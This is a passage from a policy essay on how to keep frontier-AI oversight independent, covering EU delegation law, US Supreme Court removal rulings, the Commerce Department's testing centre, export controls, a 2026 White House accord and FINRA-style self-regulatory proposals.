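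The argument's weakness is its assumption that America's threat is credible against the Commission but not against the agency. If Washington retaliated anyway, the result would be −3 for the EU and −4 for the United States, and both would have been better off without enforcement or tariffs. Bruegel replies that the United States could not sustain retaliation for long. Washington might also aim its threats at legislators, who can still change the law. In January 2026 it threatened Britain over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the communications regulator, even though ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations. Bruegel calls such threats empty, but the American government evidently thought this one was worth making.

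### The Meroni rule

EU law makes it difficult to delegate enforcement to an agency. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled for Meroni, an Italian steel company that had objected to charges on scrap metal. The Commission's predecessor had delegated power to run the scheme to outside bodies. The court held that the predecessor could delegate clearly defined executive powers, under supervision, but not wide discretion over policy.

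In 2014 the court relaxed the rule. Britain had challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to restrict short selling, which means betting that prices will fall. The court upheld the power because the law specified when the authority could use it and judges could check whether it had kept to those conditions. Ten years later the Union created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will supervise 40 financial groups directly and can fine them.

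The Meroni rule is a legal version of Tucker's demand for a clear objective, since both stop politicians from giving unelected officials a vague task. But Tucker asks whether the public can see if officials have met their goal, while the court asks how tightly the law limits their choices. A central bank has a clear target and great freedom in how to reach it, so it meets Tucker's test but might not meet the court's. The European Central Bank avoids this problem because its powers come directly from the EU treaties.

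Bruegel thinks that an agency could lawfully run investigations, test products and identify breaches. It considers the AI Act fairly safe from a Meroni challenge because much of the Act resembles ordinary product regulation. The duty to keep documents does, but it takes far more discretion to judge whether a company has done enough to prevent a catastrophe, or whether withdrawing a model is "necessary and appropriate". To delegate those powers safely, legislators would have to define the conditions more precisely, which they can hardly do until the risk can be measured better.

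### Data protection authorities

The EU already has regulators with strong legal independence. Its data protection law requires each national authority to act with "complete independence", and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early.

Their enforcement record is mixed. According to Zenner and Koomen, the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines in 2024, while about a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. They also cite Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb, who calculates that Ireland's authority dismisses 99.93 per cent of complaints without a substantive decision. Schrems has fought that authority for years, however, and a complaint that ends without a decision may have been settled to the complainant's satisfaction. The number of fines is also a crude measure because it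 ignores their size. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after a board of its European counterparts told it to impose a fine.

Ireland matters most because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and a company's home authority normally takes the lead on complaints from across the Union. Zenner and Koomen report that critics consider the Irish authority short of resources, and that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the authority's commissioners. Legal independence protects officials from a minister's orders, but it doesn't supply investigators or stop a government from choosing a sympathetic regulator. Some authorities have used their independence to act quickly, as Italy's did with its emergency order against ChatGPT in 2023.

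Partly because of this record, the EU gave the Commission direct responsibility for the largest platforms and for general-purpose AI. This prevents a frontier developer from choosing a lenient home regulator, but the Commission also negotiates with the US government.

### Proposals for a separate agency

Zenner, who heads the office of a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, propose turning an existing body that manages health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency that would investigate and fine companies. The Commission would still make policy and decide which models count as posing systemic risks, which is meant to keep the agency's discretion within the Meroni limits. The agency's leaders would serve five-year terms and could be removed only for serious misconduct or failure to meet the conditions of the job. Fees from companies would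 provide part of the budget.

This would give the agency most of the independence Tucker describes, but not a narrow mandate. It would enforce the AI Act and both platform laws, and handle some data cases. Zenner and Koomen want it to have about 450 to 500 staff, with roughly 140 working on general-purpose AI and data. They would also let the agency take on "democratic resilience" later, including action against manipulated information, if legislators pass binding rules on the subject. Europeans disagree strongly about where such rules become censorship, and an agency caught up in that argument could lose the trust it needs to judge whether a model is dangerous.

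CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) also proposes a European Digital Agency, but on grounds of competitiveness. The agency is meant to make regulation consistent across countries and less exposed to political interference. Zenner and Koomen point out that the members of CERRE, a research centre, include several companies that the agency would regulate. That is a reason for caution, although companies can have an honest interest in predictable rules.

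Bruegel supports an agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission then proposed amending the Act before it had fully taken effect. Bruegel thinks that while the law keeps changing, the people who write it need colleagues who have enforced it. Zenner and Koomen answer that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by 2028, when their agency could start. But two years of enforcement may not settle rules for a technology that changes every few months.

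The political obstacles to a separate agency may be greater than the legal ones. The Commission would lose powers, Ireland and Germany have resisted centralised regulators before, and governments dislike paying for new EU bodies. The AI Act requires the Commission itself to review by August 2029 whether the Union needs such an agency.

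## United States federal oversight after the Supreme Court ended most agency independence

The European Union could still let an independent agency enforce its AI rules, but the United States has mostly lost that option. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss, for any reason, the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. On the same day it made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Congress can still create an AI regulator with a narrow mandate, but it cannot stop a president from firing its leaders.

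### The president's power to dismiss

The first case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these failings. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

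Slaughter sued, and she had a precedent about the same agency. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court had ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt for dismissing an FTC commissioner without giving a cause. Congress had since relied on that ruling to give removal protection to the heads of dozens of other agencies.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to overrule the Court's 1935 decision on the FTC. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president and that officials who use it are the president's deputies, so the president must be able to remove them. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC now administers about 80 statutes and plainly uses executive power when it writes rules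 with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. An AI regulator that could fine a developer or block a release would almost certainly do at least one of these things.

Roberts also argued that presidential control makes officials accountable to voters, who know whom to blame when power is used badly and can vote that person out. Tucker has the same worry about unelected governors, but he would make the agency accountable to the legislature. Roberts treats that answer as part of the problem. He wrote that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more obedient to Congress. He supported this point with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the three dissenters.

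Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the dissenters that accountability to the president is only one of the values the Constitution protects. Continuity in government and the impartial administration of the law also matter, she wrote, and elected politicians had long decided how to balance them. She pointed out that presidents already had other ways to influence the FTC. They could choose its chair, use the budget process to shape its policies, and dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The agency's priorities had visibly changed under each of the last four presidents.

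Sotomayor warned that other safeguards would stop working without removal protection. A president can get around a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, as had happened at the FTC. Long terms offer little protection if the president can end them early, and enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair. She listed agencies that would probably come under direct presidential control, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

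The majority's argument is strongest for agencies like the FTC, whose instruction to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices leaves much of the policy to its leaders. Tucker made a similar complaint about the SEC's vague duties. The argument is weaker for an agency with one clear objective that outsiders can monitor, because voters could see whether its officials had done what the law required and could blame the legislators who left them in place. But the Court's rule depends on which powers an agency uses, not on how clear its objective is. The president could therefore fire the leaders of a regulator even if it met all of Tucker's criteria.

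Ending most agency independence brings back the problem of credible commitment. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more sharply from one president to the next. If a president promised that no company could release a model above some level of risk, developers would have to guess whether the promise would outlast the next election, or even hold until then if a foreign competitor seemed to be catching up.

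The Court struck down only the FTC's removal protection and left the agency with all its powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that those powers now belong to the president. He expected Congress to need enough votes to override a veto if it wanted them back. Legislators who give an AI regulator the power to halt releases should therefore assume that they are also giving it to every future president. They could try including a provision that ends the power if a court strikes down the officials' removal protection. Roberts left open what courts should do when Congress would have preferred no agency to one that the president controls.

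### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The second case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for allegedly making false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The government accepted that this protection was constitutional and argued that Trump had cause.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in her post while the litigation continued. Roberts wrote that the president should have given her notice of the evidence and a chance to reply, and that a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that requirement. Courts can also review whether the cause for removal is sufficient, considering how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Without such limits, a president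 could use any past mistake as a pretext for removal, and governors would keep that in mind when voting on interest rates. The Court did not decide whether Trump may eventually dismiss Cook, and he can try again with a proper procedure.

Roberts then upheld the protection itself on historical grounds, although neither side had asked him to. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, so it gave a bank outside its control the job of maintaining a sound currency. When Alexander Hamilton proposed a national bank in 1790, he wanted private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". The early Congresses chartered two such banks, and most of their directors did not answer to the president.

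Hamilton was describing what economists would later model as a credible commitment problem. Roberts exempted the Federal Reserve because the founders had dealt with this particular problem in a similar way, but he did not exempt every agency that faces a commitment problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court might look for founding-era precedents when it considers other officials. Nothing regulated in 1791 closely resembled a frontier model, so an AI agency would struggle to qualify for an exemption even if its commitment problem were as serious as the Federal Reserve's.

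Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and said the two decisions were in "serious tension". Under *Slaughter*, any agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power and must answer to the president. The Federal Reserve regulates banks, so the rule would seem to cover it. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether all the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are closely enough connected to monetary policy, and whether other agencies' histories might justify exceptions for them too. She thought the Court should have left the constitutional question for a case in which someone had argued it.

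Her objection is hard to answer from the history alone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, writing that doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That is a good reason to protect a central bank, but it depends on a judgement about how much damage political control would do. Someone could make a similar judgement about nuclear safety or AI, but *Slaughter* does not allow Congress to act on it.

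Congress cannot keep AI safety oversight independent by assigning it to the Federal Reserve. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling did not suggest Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes several ways Congress could still limit a president's control. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote for a commission to act, require Senate consent for more appointments, or prescribe the procedure for reaching a decision.

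Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. If the president fires the other two, the remaining three cannot act. To get a fourth vote, the president has to nominate someone the Senate will confirm, and a party-balance rule would require that person to come from outside the president's party.

Whether this voting rule makes the public safer depends on what happens while the commission cannot act. If developers need a licence before they release a model, as utilities do before they run a reactor, no new models can be released during that time, and a president who wants them released has a reason to fill the seats. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, the president can end oversight by dismissing two people, so a rule meant to protect the commission would make it easier to disable. Even in normal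 times, such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly when a dangerous model is about to become public.

Protected funding is another possibility. In 2024 the Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly request to Congress, and neither of the 2026 rulings changed that. But the bureau's experience supports Tucker's claim that one protection is of little use without the others. The Court had made the bureau's director removable at will in 2020. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the president's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment.

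Fixed procedures are probably more useful. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to consult the public before making rules and lets courts set aside decisions that lack adequate reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. An AI statute could go further by requiring a regulator to publish its test results and reasoning before approving or blocking a model. A president who disliked the likely decision could still replace the regulator, but the successor would have to explain a different decision to a judge.

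Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to halt a release to a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss. But under *Slaughter*, the decision to go to court is a core executive power, so the president would control whether the Department of Commerce brought a case at all. Like most of the tools Congress still has, this one could restrain a president who wants to punish a company without good evidence, but would do much less about one who would prefer to leave a dangerous model alone. The second problem is more likely if the main temptation is to relax safety rules to stay ahead of China.

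### Bodies that only test, advise or investigate

An agency that gives no orders may be easier to keep independent. Roberts repeated a distinction from an earlier case between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may serve only to help Congress legislate. Gibson Dunn thinks this could leave room for agencies within the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is an existing example. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot simply dismiss them.

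Congress could set up a similar office to test frontier models, investigate incidents and publish its findings. It is less clear whether that office could force a company to hand over a model, because such an order would apply the law to a private party, which is executive power under *Slaughter*. If the office had to rely on companies to volunteer their models, it would have the same weakness as Britain's AI Security Institute.

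An investigator inside the executive branch would have less protection. Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. Trump had already dismissed the vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board.

Congress might also protect people below the top of an agency. Lawyers call officials who work under an agency's head "inferior officers", and in two cases a century apart the Court let Congress restrict the removal of some of them. More recent decisions described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policy authority. A chief scientist who ran tests but had no say over releases might fit that description, but an official who granted licences would not. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) cautions that the new rulings make it easier to argue that presidents can also remove inferior officers and ordinary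 civil servants, though the rulings do not directly address either group. Sotomayor predicted in her dissent that there would be chaos in the lower courts while judges work this out.

The more an American AI body can compel companies to do, therefore, the less Congress can protect it from presidential control. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such an agency could have real power over developers, but Congress could no longer give its commissioners the removal protection that it gave the NRC's. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell introduced with senators from both parties in 2024, would have given the government's AI testing institute a basis in statute and required it to develop voluntary standards. An institute like that has a better claim to independence because it gives no orders, but companies could ignore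 it. Congress did not pass the bill, so the executive could still rename and redirect the institute by itself.

### A testing centre that also speaks for American industry

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency inside the Department of Commerce. Britain had also renamed its institute and turned its attention to security four months earlier, but Lutnick's changes went beyond a shift in emphasis.

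CAISI tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and is the industry's main contact in the government. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests abroad. This includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by other governments, a duty that has no counterpart at Britain's institute.

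CAISI's testing would fit a narrow mandate about as well as the British institute's does, but CAISI's other jobs make the results harder to trust. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and Lutnick presented the report as evidence that American AI dominated. The findings may well have been right, but CAISI belongs to a department whose purpose is to help American business, so readers could not easily tell whether it would have publicised an unfavourable comparison as widely.

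Working with a foreign partner reduces this problem somewhat. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, the British testers could have objected to a slanted account. Regular joint tests of American models would be a more demanding check, because CAISI would sometimes have to publish results that embarrass the companies it is supposed to support.

### Export controls as safety policy

In June 2026 the government went far beyond testing models. Export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI changed a release at the government's request. That month Trump also ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. He was apparently reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

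Governments use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The Department of Commerce administers most American controls on commercial technology, so the department that promotes the AI industry and tests its models can also restrict its sales. When customers use a model over the internet, a limit on foreign access can easily become a limit on everyone, because a company may not know where its users are or who they work for.

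Officials had published no standard for these decisions, so other developers could not tell whether a certain level of hacking ability would lead to the same treatment, or whether the government was mainly worried about weak safeguards or Chinese customers. How a company should respond depends on the concern, since it can improve its safeguards but can do little about a decision officials made for trade reasons.

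There is a reasonable case for acting this way. A model that can break into computer networks might do serious damage before an agency finished consulting on a rule. Officials may also have classified evidence, or fear that describing a dangerous capability would help someone exploit it. In a real emergency, most people would want the government to use whatever powers it had.

The case against unpublished requirements is that they cause problems after the emergency ends. Developers cannot design a model to meet a requirement they have not seen, and they cannot check whether a competitor has received easier terms. If officials later relax a restriction, outsiders will not know whether the model became safer or the company became more useful to the government. The Cato Institute's complaint about unexplained sanctions applies fully here.

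Export controls are also exempt from the best safeguard that Congress has left. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes decisions made under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public consultation and allow ordinary judicial review. An informal request is even harder to challenge because there may be no decision for a court to examine. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but a company that may need the government's permission to sell its next model abroad has a strong reason to agree.

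An independent regulator could have taken over only part of these decisions. Whether to deny a technology to China is a question of foreign policy, which Alesina and Tabellini also leave to politicians. But an expert body could have measured the models' capabilities and published as much of the evidence as security allowed. Officials would then have had to explain whether they were responding to that evidence or to something else.

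### The September accord

In the autumn the administration chose a lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

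Each company agreed to monitor its models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator would check that these controls worked, and a board committee would receive both sets of findings. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text allows for the measures to become laws or regulations later.

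The accord covers some of the risks that Tucker would expect the public to agree on, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk or name a body that can decide whether a company has broken its promise. If two companies found the same danger in testing, one could release its model and the other could hold back without either clearly violating the accord. The accord also does nothing about developers that did not sign it.

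### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated task is to coordinate the government's efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", the term he had told agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

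Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a senior defence official responsible for research; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Congress wanted the FTC's commissioners to enforce the law with some independence from the president, but its chairman now helps lead a presidential group whose purpose is to keep American AI companies ahead. If the FTC had to decide whether one of those companies had misled the public about safety, Ferguson would have to judge the company while also helping American AI companies stay ahead, and the president could dismiss him over the result.

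The group held its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, says the group reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that the group had also agreed on how to make sure companies carried out the accord.

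The science advisers' three subjects would be a sensible starting point for a narrow safety mandate, but the group they are advising has a much wider one. Like the EU's AI Office, it has to consider both safety and the industry's success, but its announced purpose puts American leadership first. If its members concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and that delaying it would help a Chinese competitor, that purpose would give them a reason to allow the release.

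The accord became a little more specific on 3 December, when members of the group met the signatories. The White House announced dates afterwards (CNA, 2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
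| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Dates make a promise easier to monitor, so journalists can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But every item on the list is a step in setting up a process. A company could meet all four deadlines with an undemanding auditor and weak standards, while a more careful company could miss one because it was still looking for people able to do the work.

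At the same meeting, the officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that secures digital messages and payments, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be correct, but the reassurance came from the companies that had made the discoveries and from officials whose stated task is to keep those companies in the lead. The auditors may not give the public a second opinion, because under the accord they report to a committee of the audited company's board.

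## Private overseers under public supervision: the FINRA-style plan and state audit laws

Several proposals from 2026 would put a shared private body between AI companies and the government, in place of the separate auditors that companies hire under the White House accord. Most copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

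Supporters hope that a private overseer could hire experts whom a government department can't afford and update its rules as fast as models change. Since *Slaughter*, some also see it as a way to keep a president from controlling oversight. The danger is that the companies would end up supervising themselves.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit funded mainly by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokers, licenses them, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong, so they cannot avoid a strict rule by resigning.

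To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and their records. If a firm contests an alleged violation, a FINRA panel hears the case, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

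The SEC originally had a smaller role. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to take the lead and the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a Cato Institute essay, self-regulation left gaps, Congress gave the SEC power in 1975 to review many more rules and disciplinary decisions, and the SEC also put informal pressure on the private bodies.

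The courts have also favored public oversight. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. Expulsion would have driven the firm out of the securities business. Under the Constitution, Congress generally cannot give a private body that much power over unwilling firms unless a public official has the final say.

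A private AI regulator that could block a model would face the same limit, since its decision might cost a company billions of dollars. Cato argues that weak supervision would let a private body use public power without answering to the public, while strong supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

### The proposals of 2026

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Every company with a frontier model would belong to it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the organization.

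Google's organisation would start without common safety standards. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest that it had kept to the framework. Auditors might examine the models themselves, but only after the organisation had adopted technical standards. Until then, a developer could pass its audit more easily by promising less.

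Google also wants auditors to work from a standard set of documents, let companies correct problems before the report is final, and send the report confidentially to the organisation. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about security flaws, but it would also leave the public with what Tucker calls a "trust us" regime, like bank supervision.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a plan that put more emphasis on testing models. Under *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would let a standards body review their models for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. Developers would at first help design the tests, which the body would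 update perhaps every quarter. Later, the body would write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

Participation would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not specify who would decide when the tests had proved effective. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary, a far larger decision than whether one model has passed a test.

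Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This plan is closer to the FINRA-style plan than it appears, because the FAA left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Either design would need experts from the industry. They differ on whether a private body or a government agency would make the first binding decision.

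Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third plan, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg in July that the plan would give a larger role in setting standards to AI companies and to Wall Street, which worried about cyberattacks. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were still unclear.

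By September, work on a federally supervised body had stalled. A draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

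OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself.

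Without a supervising agency, this body would lack much of what makes FINRA work. A developer could ignore its rules or resign, and a company it treated unfairly could not appeal to a public official. Rivals that agree on when to release products may also break competition law. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like an attempt to keep competitors out.

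Only Congress could make membership compulsory. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, but 11 senators and up to 40 representatives to override a veto. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. He might still accept a plan that his own treasury secretary helped write and leading companies support.

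### A board the president cannot dismiss

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed design. Any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would have to follow the organisation's rules. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas gives this job to the agency because the organisation's members could set the boundary to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them.

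Thomas would build the supervisor on the part of CAISI that tests models. He thinks the SEC has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organisations but could not judge a cyber or biological threat. The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the organisation's answer was inadequate. If the supervisor could not step in this way, the organisation might write one adequate set of rules and stop.

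The organisation's examiners would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would also audit models that a company uses only internally, which a review before public release would miss. The organisation would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a court.

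The money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. For example, a charge of 0.1 per cent on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million, enough to hire 100 such engineers and leave half the money for other expenses. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so no single developer could punish the organisation by withholding funds. The funding would not be completely separate from the developers, since Google both develops frontier models and sells computing.

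Thomas claims that this structure could restore some of the independence that federal agencies have lost. The president can dismiss the supervisor's leaders but not the members of a private board. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three.

Of Tucker's three attributes, the board would have job security and a fairly safe budget, but much less control over its instruments, because none of its new rules could take effect without the supervisor's approval. A president who wanted weaker oversight could have the supervisor reject new rules. Repealing an existing rule would be harder, since Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review. The board could therefore defend old rules more easily than it could make new ones, which is a drawback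 when models change every few months.

The design also gives the industry a lot of control over who fills the board's independent seats. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. Thomas wants this rule so that companies respect the people who regulate them. Suppose the board has eight independent members and six from the industry. Three industry members could block any candidate, since the other three would not be a majority. If they blocked every replacement, the industry would have a six-to-five majority once three independent members' terms had expired. Requiring outgoing members to stay until they are replaced would prevent this.

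The AI board might not be protected from the president either. Google cites the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, as one of its models. That board is legally a private non-profit, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that its members had too much protection from removal. The SEC appointed those members, and both sides in the case accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes. FINRA chooses its own governors, so it is better protected. Thomas suggests that the statute could name the AI board's first independent members or create a committee to select them. The more the government is involved in choosing members, the easier it is to argue that they are public officials whom the president may dismiss.

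Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He argues for a private body because Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination but has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory organisations. This is a reasonable point about American politics, but it would carry less weight in Britain, where Parliament can still protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal.

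### What the credit-rating agencies got wrong

Credit-rating agencies show how badly private checking can fail. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a good rating was close to a permit to sell. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Of those securities, 83 per cent later lost that rating.

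Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators. The analogy fits the White House accord well, because each company picks its auditor and can hire a different one next year. Industry funding is most dangerous when the company that pays can also choose who checks it. The analogy fits FINRA less well, because brokers pay for FINRA but cannot take their fees to a more lenient competitor. Utilities likewise pay fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and cannot choose another regulator.

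A single organisation can still drift towards the industry's view. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a board's public members may acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a formally independent majority may not remain independent in practice. Few people understand frontier models without ties to the companies that make them. Paul Christiano, one of the people the three companies considered as a scientific adviser to their new body, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as 李 reports.

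Nguyen and colleagues propose that the people who define what counts as safe be funded only from outside the industry. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than board seats do. But if Congress provided the outside money each year, politicians would gain the control over the budget that Tucker warns about.

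### Access, secrets and public trust

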